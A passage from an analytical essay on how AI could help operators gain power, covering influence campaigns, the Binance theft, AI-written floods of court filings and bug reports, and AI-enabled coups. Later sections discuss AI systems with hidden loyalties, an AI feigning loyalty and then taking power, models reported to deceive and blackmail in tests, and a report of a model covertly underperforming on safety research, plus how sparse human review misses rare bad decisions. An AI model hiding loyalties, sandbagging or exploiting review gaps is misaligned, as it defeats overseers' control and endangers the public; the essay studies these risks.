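OpenAI placed this campaign in category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign's messages spread, not how many people they convince. OpenAI had never disrupted a campaign at that level. None of the five AI-assisted campaigns it reported on in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

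The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered real publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names, published or republished by about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

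The mass-produced part of the Iranian campaign therefore achieved very little. The part that needed an editor's approval reached real publications, but it amounted to nearly 100 articles over about 15 months. One busy freelance journalist could write that many, six or seven a month, without AI. OpenAI said the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

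OpenAI reports only the campaigns that it catches using its products. An operator with its own model, or a downloaded one, would not appear in its reports. So the two cases are better evidence of what ordinary state propagandists do with a commercial chatbot than of what a company with millions of copies of a model could do.

### Four months of preparation, four hours of theft

The Binance theft of October 2026 combined impersonation with a break-in. According to the company's account, summarised in The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the attackers first compromised an employee's computer in June, and Binance noticed and replaced it. In September, another engineer interviewed for a job at a fictitious company and met its supposed chief executive online, and the attackers compromised a second computer. On October 20, they used one of Binance's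 internal AI tools to help reach two more. Nine days later, they took about $6.3 billion in nearly four hours. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Commentators dispute how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now". Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He considered every step conventional except the use of Binance's own AI tool, and said of the rest that "none of it required a model". Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents carried out the theft, but thought its speed suggested that the thieves had used AI to improve their methods.

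Segal's view fits the published facts best. The first transfers took four minutes, but ordinary software can move money that fast, and thieves used sham job interviews long before they had chatbots. Binance also had an interest in blaming a new technology instead of its own security. Zhao may still be right about hacking in general.

Persistence seems to have mattered more than speed. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but one success was enough. The company had caught the June intrusion without stopping the attackers for good. Detecting an attempt protects an organisation only if it can also identify the attackers and keep them from trying again, and North Korean hackers can come back under another name. AI could make this persistence much cheaper, so a group that can court a few engineers for months today might be able to court thousands.

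### Strangers and editors

There are good reasons to doubt that AI will change opinions on a mass scale. Most people spend little time on politics and have plenty of other things to read. The participants in the experiments were paid volunteers with nothing else to do in the chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. They also point out that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a mediocre message can have more effect than an excellent one if many more people see it.

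People also give less weight to what strangers say. In the experiments, the AI and its human rivals were all strangers to the participants, so the AI's lead might not hold against a friend or a family doctor. But warning labels may not help much, since studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

Opponents can use AI too. If two campaigns use equally persuasive AI on the same voters, much of the effect should cancel out. The AI's developer could still gain an advantage, because it decides which positions its models will argue for. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a developer doesn't have to compete for their attention as an outside campaign would. But its persuasion would be visible to journalists, researchers and rivals, who can ask the same chatbot the same questions and publish the answers.

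The main reply to the sceptics is that an operator may not need to sway mass opinion. Schroeder and colleagues make this argument about Africa, where only 36 percent of people used the internet in 2025. Those who are online include many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders whom everyone else listens to. A false story can pass from them to radio and conversation, losing the clues that might have exposed it. Officials may also mistake a fake online consensus for public opinion. The researchers note that low internet access also restricts the threat, because offline institutions and people's trust in one another still filter what gets through.

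The Iranian articles fit this argument, since a few editors mattered more than all the comments. A swarm might also do damage by silencing a few people. If a thousand fake accounts drive one investigative reporter out of the profession, the operator benefits without persuading anybody.

But scale helps much less when an operator needs to persuade a few important people, just as it helps a hacker less when there is only one target. A country has only one finance minister, and each clumsy attempt puts that minister on guard, so success depends more on judging that particular person well. The experiments give little sign that AI is unusually good at this, since tailoring arguments to individuals barely helped. However, the models knew only a few facts about each participant, far less than an AI would know about someone after working with them for a year.

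### When more than one person must agree

Suppose all five members of a board oppose a proposal and decide independently, and an AI has a 48 percent chance of changing each member's mind, as it did with opponents in the 2026 experiments. The AI would persuade all five only 2.5 percent of the time, so a unanimity rule is a strong defence even against a very good persuader. A majority rule is a fairly weak defence, because the AI would persuade at least three members 46 percent of the time. A human persuader with a 34 percent chance per member would win over all five about 0.5 percent of the time and a majority about 22 percent of the time.

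The true figures are probably lower, because agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences, whereas a board member may have to answer for a bad decision. The participants in the experiments were poor at judging the AI's claims, but board members can ask their staff to check them, and a member who finds a false claim can warn the others. But members who are convinced may persuade the rest, and an argument that works on one may work on all five, especially if they all consult the same AI.

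Impersonation has a similar limit. Someone who passes for a chief executive gains only the powers that the chief executive can use alone. If a payment needs a second person's approval, the impostor has to deceive or impersonate that person too, which is much harder if they confirm the request face to face.

The Binance thieves avoided this problem by taking over computers that the exchange's systems trusted, so they didn't have to talk anyone into the transfers. But Tether, Circle and Coinbase, longtime rivals of Binance, quickly froze around $2.5 billion of the stolen money. Roberts reports that the rest is gone for good. It was in currencies such as Bitcoin, which has no issuer that can freeze it.

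Even short-lived persuasion can be enough for a single decision. In one of the 2026 experiments, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The effect had disappeared when people were asked to donate again four and a half months later, but the charity kept the money it had already raised. Similarly, the sale of a company could still stand after the directors who voted for it change their minds. Running a company or a ministry requires longer-lasting persuasion, because employees, courts and banks have to keep accepting the new leader's instructions, and they have months to compare what they have been told.

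## Institutions that rely on requests being costly to make

Someone can slow a court down by filing more paperwork than its staff can read, without breaking in or winning over a judge. Courts have to read what people file, and regulators, planning offices, journals and the maintainers of free software are in a similar position. They are staffed on the assumption that most people with something to say won't write it down, because a legal complaint or a technical report used to take days. Chatbots can now draft one in minutes, and there is already a fair amount of evidence about the effects, mostly from the United States.

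### Sixty days behind after thirty

An office that receives 300 cases a day but can decide only 100 falls 200 cases further behind every day. After 30 days it has a backlog of 6,000 cases, which is 60 days of work. If it handles cases in the order they arrive, someone who applies on day 31 will wait about two months, even if her case needs only five minutes.

The backlog also remains long after the surge in requests ends. If arrivals then fall to 90 a day, the office can clear only 10 old cases a day, so it needs 600 days to clear what built up in 30.

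Overloaded offices usually spend less time on each case, turn some away or change the rules. Careless work or new restrictions may therefore appear before longer waits do.

### Comments to regulators

US federal agencies must consider public comments before they make or repeal a rule. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). About 8.5 million used real people's names and details without their consent, as Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports. One comment was submitted in the name of someone who had died seven years earlier.

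In 2017, the broadband industry paid for a campaign that sent the FCC millions of fake comments in favour of repealing net neutrality rules, and a single college student sent about 7.7 million against repeal. Neither used a chatbot. The FCC voted for repeal that December, but its majority had proposed it in May, before most of the comments arrived, so the fake comments probably didn't change the decision. They did make the public comments as a whole nearly useless as a guide to public opinion.

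Three firms that generated fake comments paid $4.4 million in penalties, and the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud (Next TV, *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*). The penalties come to about 50 cents for each of the 8.5 million comments. Security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) pointed out that investigators caught this scheme because it was fairly crude, and warned that AI could produce comments that seem genuine.

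The best-known AI case so far came in June 2025. After nearly two years of work, Southern California's air pollution authority had proposed fees on gas water heaters and furnaces. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments generated through CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, according to KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026).

AI-written comments may have changed this decision, though it's hard to tell. Government Technology reports that a public affairs consultant has taken credit for the campaign, but consultants have an interest in looking effective. It is also unclear how many of the comments were false. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) reports that when staff contacted a sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they hadn't written. According to QOSHE's *Does the public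 comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), the agency's own executive director got an email thanking him for his "opposition" to the rule. But many of the other comments may have come from real residents who opposed the rules and pressed a button to have software write their letters. State lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate.

Reading 20,000 comments at two minutes each would take one person about four months. But if the comments mattered, it was probably because they gave the impression of a large crowd, as fake personas do in political campaigns, rather than because they used up staff time.

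### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best measurements come from US federal courts, which record every filing. For about two decades, the share of federal civil cases involving people without lawyers held steady at about 11 percent, excluding cases brought by prisoners. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that this share reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers barely changed. The increase came mostly in areas where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit, with almost no increase in areas like patents.

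The average self-represented case also produces more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record the filings, orders and other events in a case, and found that the average number in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Because there were also more cases, total entries from self-represented cases were 158 percent above their earlier level by mid-2025.

AI probably accounts for much of the rise in filings without a lawyer. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, who says nobody has proved that AI caused it, and points out that rising debt also sends people to court. Such filings rose after the 2008 financial crisis too, but by about 13 percent over six years, compared with nearly 80 percent this time. Shah and Levy also ran a random sample of complaints through an AI-text detector,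 which flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), by Zhang, Esposito and Yang, who work for an AI company, uses prisoners as a comparison group, a sensible choice because few of them can use a chatbot. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more among everyone else than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after an adjustment for earlier trends.

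The queue example implies that waits in the federal courts should have grown, since only Congress can create new judgeships, but so far they haven't. Self-represented cases end about as quickly as they did before the pandemic, and with much the same mix of dismissals, settlements and judgments. This may be partly because the total number of civil cases was only 14 percent above its earlier average. If judges and their staff worked the same hours as before, the average case got about 13 percent less of their time, which could easily go unnoticed in figures for how long cases take.

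The load also falls on opposing parties, who have to pay lawyers to answer each lawsuit. Self-represented employment lawsuits rose 49 percent in 2025, according to a law firm's count reported in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026).

### Invented citations

Some AI-written filings cite cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It had about 712 entries at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 10, 2026, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill AI (2026).

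These are the invented citations that somebody caught. A clerk can look up a case in minutes, so an invented one usually just wastes an afternoon and angers the judge. But sometimes nobody checks. In 2025, a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on cases nobody could find. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it, and it stood until the wife appealed.

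There is much less evidence about planning offices. In Britain, a service launched in 2025 finds grounds for objecting to a planning application and writes the letter for about £45. Planning lawyers have seen objections that cite earlier decisions nobody can trace. Planning officers are supposed to weigh the grounds for an objection, so fifty letters making the same argument shouldn't count for more than one, but officers still have to read all fifty to find out that the argument is the same. Nobody seems to have counted how many planning decisions such letters have delayed or changed.

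### When the reports got better

Software maintainers' problem got worse after the quality of submissions improved. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed accounts of the security reports his small team receives.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
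| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Usual level | About 15% |
| 2025 | More than twice the 2024 level | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | Four to five times the 2024 level | 15–16% |

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about a fifth of the vulnerability reports submitted to curl in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text, and many of the others were also worthless. In one week that December, the curl team received twelve reports through its main channel and confirmed none. curl had paid more than $100,000 in rewards for 87 real vulnerabilities since 2019, but it ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit junk.

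The junk did stop, but good reports took its place. Almost all of them now involve AI, and *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) lists more than two dozen other projects whose developers have noticed the same trend, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. In mid-2025, curl received two reports a week and 5 percent of them were real, which meant about one real vulnerability every ten weeks. By May 2026, it was receiving more than one report a day and about one real vulnerability a week. Each real vulnerability needs a fix, a test and a public notice, while the team can close a junk report once it recognizes it as junk. Stenberg was already working more than 50 hours a week, and wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

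The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Nothing bad had come of it by August, although Stenberg (2026) acknowledged in *What the bliss taught us* that it was too early to be sure. In September, a researcher at Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity flaw in nearly three years. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The team could pick out the report that mattered most despite being badly overloaded, but it would not have accepted the same report in July.

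HackerOne, which handles security reports for many organisations, also paused the Internet Bug Bounty in spring 2026, citing how quickly AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws. The scheme had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used tool for running web software, relied on that money and had to pause its own rewards.

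### What it costs to keep people out

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting submissions for a while in 2023 after AI pushed them to five times the usual number. A court can't refuse to hear cases for a month, so it has to find ways to discourage or sort them. All of these methods have drawbacks, many of which affect people who did nothing wrong.

Fees are the most direct way to make requests costly again. Filing a federal civil case costs $405, which is 56 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage but trivial for a large company. A higher fee would therefore deter low-paid people before it deterred large companies. Courts can waive the fee for the poor, but then someone has to process the waivers. Stenberg decided against charging for bug reports, partly because a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

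Identity checks by email would have stopped most of the fake FCC comments, since those filed in dead people's names would have gone unconfirmed. An agency doesn't need to check everyone. If one comment in ten is forged, staff who contact 30 randomly chosen commenters have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one forgery, provided people reply. But some people, such as employees reporting on their own company, have good reasons not to give a regulator their names.

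Limits per person work well against one prolific author. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health capped grant applications at six per scientist per year, after one scientist sent more than 40 in a single round. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court banned a disbarred lawyer from filing anything more himself in his own case, because he had "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). But limits would do little about the general rise in lawsuits. In a sample of complaints from self-represented litigants, 79 percent of those with strong signs of AI drafting came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before (Cohen-Sasson 2026, *The New Pro Se*).

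Punishment hasn't stopped invented citations so far. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving lawyers in Charlotin's database for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for roughly the first nine months of 2026. The numbers might have been higher without sanctions. Lawyers can also lose their licence, a risk that most people who represent themselves don't face.

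The remaining option is to use AI to sort what AI has written. In the queue example, suppose that 100 of the 300 daily cases are genuine, and that software removes 90 percent of the others while wrongly rejecting 2 percent of the genuine ones. The office now receives 118 cases a day. After 30 days it is 540 cases behind instead of 6,000, but it has also turned away 60 people with genuine cases. Anyone the software rejects may reasonably ask for a person to look again, which puts the case back in the queue. Guidance from the federal courts' governing body currently bars judges from using AI to draft opinions. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule or creating a new lower court that would handle the simplest cases mostly with AI.

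curl found another option, which was to give up some secrecy. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw.

### People who could not afford a lawyer

Some of the extra requests are probably legitimate claims rather than attacks. Many people have a good claim but no money for a lawyer, and the effort of writing used to keep them out as effectively as it kept out cranks. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements in self-represented cases that ended within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. A settlement usually means the other side gave something up, so at least some of the new claims were probably worth something.

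Cohen-Sasson's findings are less encouraging for individual cases. Complaints with strong signs of AI drafting cited more law than others from the same period, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. Chatbots may make weak cases look strong. Alternatively, people who leave obvious traces of AI in a complaint may be less careful in other ways, while careful users go undetected. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard has value even for people who lose, and that more people win if filings increase and the success rate stays the same.

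Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* reports that some judges therefore want courts to change how they manage cases instead of restricting who can bring them. This is fairer than raising fees, but it takes longer and needs money that courts may not have.

### Forty thousand litigants without a leader

Nearly all of this pressure comes from people acting independently. Tens of thousands of different people, each with a separate grievance, filed the 41,490 self-represented cases of 2025, and Shah and Levy attribute the surge to "the uncoordinated actions of many individual people". Stenberg's reporters compete with one another to find the same flaws. This evidence supports premise 2 quite well, since the effort of writing was protecting these institutions, but it has little bearing on premise 3, which requires a great deal of work under one direction.

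A single operator could presumably send far more requests than a crowd of amateurs and time them better, but it would also give the institution one party to act against. The Florida court dealt with its flood of filings by barring one man, and it could not have barred 40,000 strangers with a right to be heard. An operator can avoid this for a while by using other people's names, as happened at the FCC, where the attorney general's findings came four years after the comments.

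Even a successful flood of requests only delays a decision and doesn't let the sender make it. Delay greatly helps a company that can keep selling a disputed product until the court rules, but it hurts one that can't open a factory until an official signs the permit. Of all these cases, the vote in Southern California comes closest to an outsider getting the decision it wanted. It took 20,000 comments and a consultant to block a set of fees on gas heaters, and the board's members kept their seats and powers and can vote on similar rules again.

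## When the AI acts for an operator

Premise 5 is that the operator can direct the AI and keep control of it. Leaders who rely on human staff can't assume they have this kind of control, because officials can delay carrying out orders and soldiers can refuse to leave their barracks.

### People who can refuse

In March 1920, the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz took over Berlin with a brigade, and Germany's elected government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike brought the city to a halt. He gave up after four days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

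Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and a working population. This dependence spreads power through a society regardless of its constitution. Amodei adds that an autocracy can be only as repressive as the people who carry out its orders are willing to be.

Suppose a plan needs 20 people, each of whom is 90 percent likely to cooperate. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12 percent. If an AI no cleverer than these people replaces 15 of them and always obeys, the chance rises to 59 percent.

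People don't decide independently. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's research on why military coups succeed or fail. In Singh's account, soldiers badly want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to be on the side that will win. Their expectations about what other soldiers will do can therefore matter more than which side they prefer. A minority sometimes succeeds because its opponents don't know they are the majority.

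Coups are still risky. Political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and only about half succeeded. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution. Davidson thinks these countries are more vulnerable to an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power, as happened in Venezuela.

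New rulers also have to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with it. He thinks very powerful AI could weaken this check too, by doing the work of people who no longer want to cooperate.

### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could make a seizure of power easier, and proposes safeguards against each.

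| Risk factor | What it means | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI staff loyal to a leader | Systems in a government, army or company openly obey one person | Train AI to follow the law; divide control of military systems among several officials |
| Hidden loyalties | Systems seem to serve an institution but secretly serve someone else | Independent audits of models, training data and code; several suppliers |
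| Exclusive access | A few people have much better AI than everyone else | Disclose what models can do and who uses them; share access widely |

Replacing officials with AI copies openly loyal to the operator would be the clearest case of power through numbers, since each copy need only be as good as the official it replaces. Forethought estimates that an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030, if AI by then uses computing as efficiently as the human brain does. Because copies don't sleep, they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Even if that is a thousand times too high, they could do the work of at least 5 million people, while the US federal government has roughly two million civilian employees.

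Copies of an AI in a data centre can't arrest anyone or guard a building. The three researchers are most worried about armies in which robots and drones have fully replaced soldiers, and no country has such an army. An operator whose AI offers only speed and numbers could therefore replace much of a ministry's staff long before it could replace a battalion's soldiers.

Replacing most of the staff may not be enough either, because the people who remain can still have a large effect. On January 25, 2019, the 35th day of a partial US government shutdown, the absence of ten air traffic controllers briefly stopped flights into LaGuardia Airport in New York. The shutdown ended that afternoon, and most people saw the absences as one of the reasons.

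The danger of exclusive access depends more on the quality of the AI. Forethought has in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategy and weapons design. If everyone had such systems, rivals could keep one another in check. The danger comes when one company gets far ahead and only a few of its leaders can use its best models without restrictions.

Hidden loyalties are harder to assess. Researchers have deliberately trained models to conceal their aims, but in April 2025 Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover. The training also took so much technical work that doing this to a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult. These protections weaken as deception becomes more sophisticated and AI does more of the work. An audit just before an army buys a system might come too late, because the AI that helped build it could already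 have been compromised.

An AI can become too obedient without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, managers at an AI company reject ethical limits on an engineering system because the limits would slow its work. In another, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys systems trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first.

Leaders have a right to give orders, and the law is often unclear in a crisis. A soldier can work out what to do at the time, perhaps badly, but somebody has to decide in advance how far an AI may judge for itself. People may reasonably worry about a weapon that decides which orders are legal.

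### Who might try

Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. For hidden loyalties, it considers company leaders the greatest risk.

Amodei ranks the threats differently, putting the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a record of high-tech surveillance. Democracies with advanced AI come second, followed by other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. These companies have the computers, models and expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would have to do would be illegal or at least extremely suspicious.

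Amodei admits it is awkward for the head of an AI company to write this list. His ranking also supports the export controls he wants, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The ranking is still reasonable if the main question is who already has police and soldiers. Forethought is more concerned with who can shape an AI before anyone else sees it, and by that measure companies are more worrying.

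Both think the number of people involved matters. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that they would need too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Democracies' safeguards against turning their armed forces on their own citizens rely partly on those forces being made up of citizens.

A balance of power between countries wouldn't solve this problem. Amodei points out that several states with equally good AI might deter one another while each represses its own population, which would have no comparable AI. The same could happen on a smaller scale within companies. Competition from OpenAI gives an Anthropic employee more influence over Anthropic only by letting her threaten to change jobs.

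### Safeguards a leader could remove

A powerful leader could remove Forethought's safeguards. The three researchers accept that this risk is real but think even imperfect safeguards would help. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, although it can put a lot of pressure on the supplier. Removing a safeguard may also alert people who would otherwise have noticed nothing.

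The best argument for safeguards is probably that they could stop opportunists. Many people who would never spend years planning a coup might take power if they had an easy chance. A rule that requires two people to approve any use of an unrestricted model may stop a chief executive who acts on impulse, though it won't stop a determined one with a loyal deputy.

Buying military systems from several suppliers is a weaker safeguard against a coup than it seems. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that it could be enough for 10 percent of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to a plotter if the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis. To stop the coup, the other 90 percent would have to recognise the lawful government and defend it, which brings back the problem of letting weapons make legal judgments.

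### Would the AI hand over what it won?

If outsiders can't tell whom an AI is really loyal to, its operator may not be able to tell either. Forethought accepts that people might stage a coup with an AI that was only pretending to be on their side. The coup could succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

Amodei doesn't think AI will inevitably seek power, and he criticises arguments that claim to prove it from first principles. But he describes training a model as closer to growing something than building it, and says models have deceived and blackmailed people in tests. If the companies that make these systems can't predict their behaviour well, a general or president who buys one is even less able to predict it.

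Like an operator who relies on an AI, rulers have long relied on guards who could turn on them. In AD 193, Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned off the throne. But a ruler can watch his guards for years, pay them well and set rival units against one another. An operator can test an AI on thousands of small jobs without learning much about how it would behave on the one job that would make it more powerful than its operator. Setting copies of one model against one another may not help, because they could easily all turn on the operator together.

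This should deter a careful operator, particularly one who is already rich or in office. It is much less reassuring for everyone else, because a reckless operator might go ahead anyway. In that case, Premise 5 would be false, but the AI's victims would be no better off.

A model might also refuse to take part, or do the work badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when coding work was framed as safety research, compared with about 16 percent when similar work was framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing less on the safety work. An operator whose plan depended on thousands of such tasks might not find out which ones the AI had neglected until the plan failed. But the company that trains a model can try to train this behaviour out of it.

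### Five thousand decisions a day

An operator who doesn't fully trust an AI can check its work, but loses the advantage of speed by doing so. Suppose 1,000 copies each make five decisions a day that need human review, and one person can properly review 200 a day, at about two and a half minutes each. The operator would need 25 reviewers. With only one, the operator must either cut output to what 40 copies can produce or approve 96 percent of the decisions unread.

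Most companies could afford 25 reviewers, but a million copies would need 25,000. An operator who hired that many would again have the kind of staff the AI was supposed to make unnecessary, a large group of people who knew what was going on and could refuse to approve it.

The number of reviewers depends heavily on how often the AI needs a decision. If each copy needed one every five days, 1,000 people could review the work of a million copies. But copies that worked at ten times human speed would need ten times as many decisions a day, and the operator would again need 10,000 reviewers.

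Checking a random sample takes less work, and it works well against common mistakes. If 100 of the 5,000 decisions are bad, one person who reads 200 at random has about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to 34 percent if ten are bad, and to 4 percent if only one is. An operator attempting something illegal has the most reason to worry about a single bad decision, since it could expose the whole plan.

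The operator could also have other copies of the AI review the work and pass on only the hardest cases. Most companies will probably do this for ordinary work. It fails if the reviewers miss the same things as the copies they review, which is likely when they all run the same model. A model from another developer might catch more, but the operator would be showing the plan to a competitor's product.

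Much of the work doesn't need this kind of review. For example, nobody had to approve each step OpenAI's agents took on the Navier–Stokes problem, because a wrong step did no harm. Supervision slows an operator down most when the AI's actions affect other people and can't be undone.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Military targeting is an extreme example of such decisions. The US and Israeli war against Iran began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

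At that rate, careful review would have needed a lot of people. Twenty teams working around the clock could have spent 29 minutes on each target, and a hundred teams more than two hours, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people approved targets without looking at them properly.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

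Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If he didn't know, Anthropic could not check how the military was using its model.

The suggested causes call for different remedies. If the main problem was outdated intelligence, a reviewer with an hour to decide might still have approved the strike because her information would have been wrong, and newer information would have helped more than extra time. If people ignored warnings or trusted the AI too readily, more reviewers with more time might have prevented the deaths. These explanations can also be true together, since a fast system can use outdated information before anyone updates it.

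Nothing in these reports suggests that the armed forces lost command of Maven. Premise 5 requires an operator to stay in control, which an operator can do while making terrible mistakes. Someone trying to seize power might not care much about mistakes that harm other people, and would then need far fewer reviewers than a government that takes the laws of war seriously.

### Outside evaluators

Reviewers employed by the operator answer to it. In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research welcomed the promise in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

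Until then, outside testers had worked under tight restrictions. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Anthropic gave METR much better terms in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

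METR soon had to use that right. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they couldn't check much of the reasoning.

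A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy justifies keeping the evidence from the public but not from a committee that can read it in private.

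The assessment was also small. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in those eleven weeks as it used to make in twenty-two, so the evaluators had about half as long to examine the same amount of change as they would have had before.

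Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with banks is weak here, because a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, while METR can only publish what it finds.

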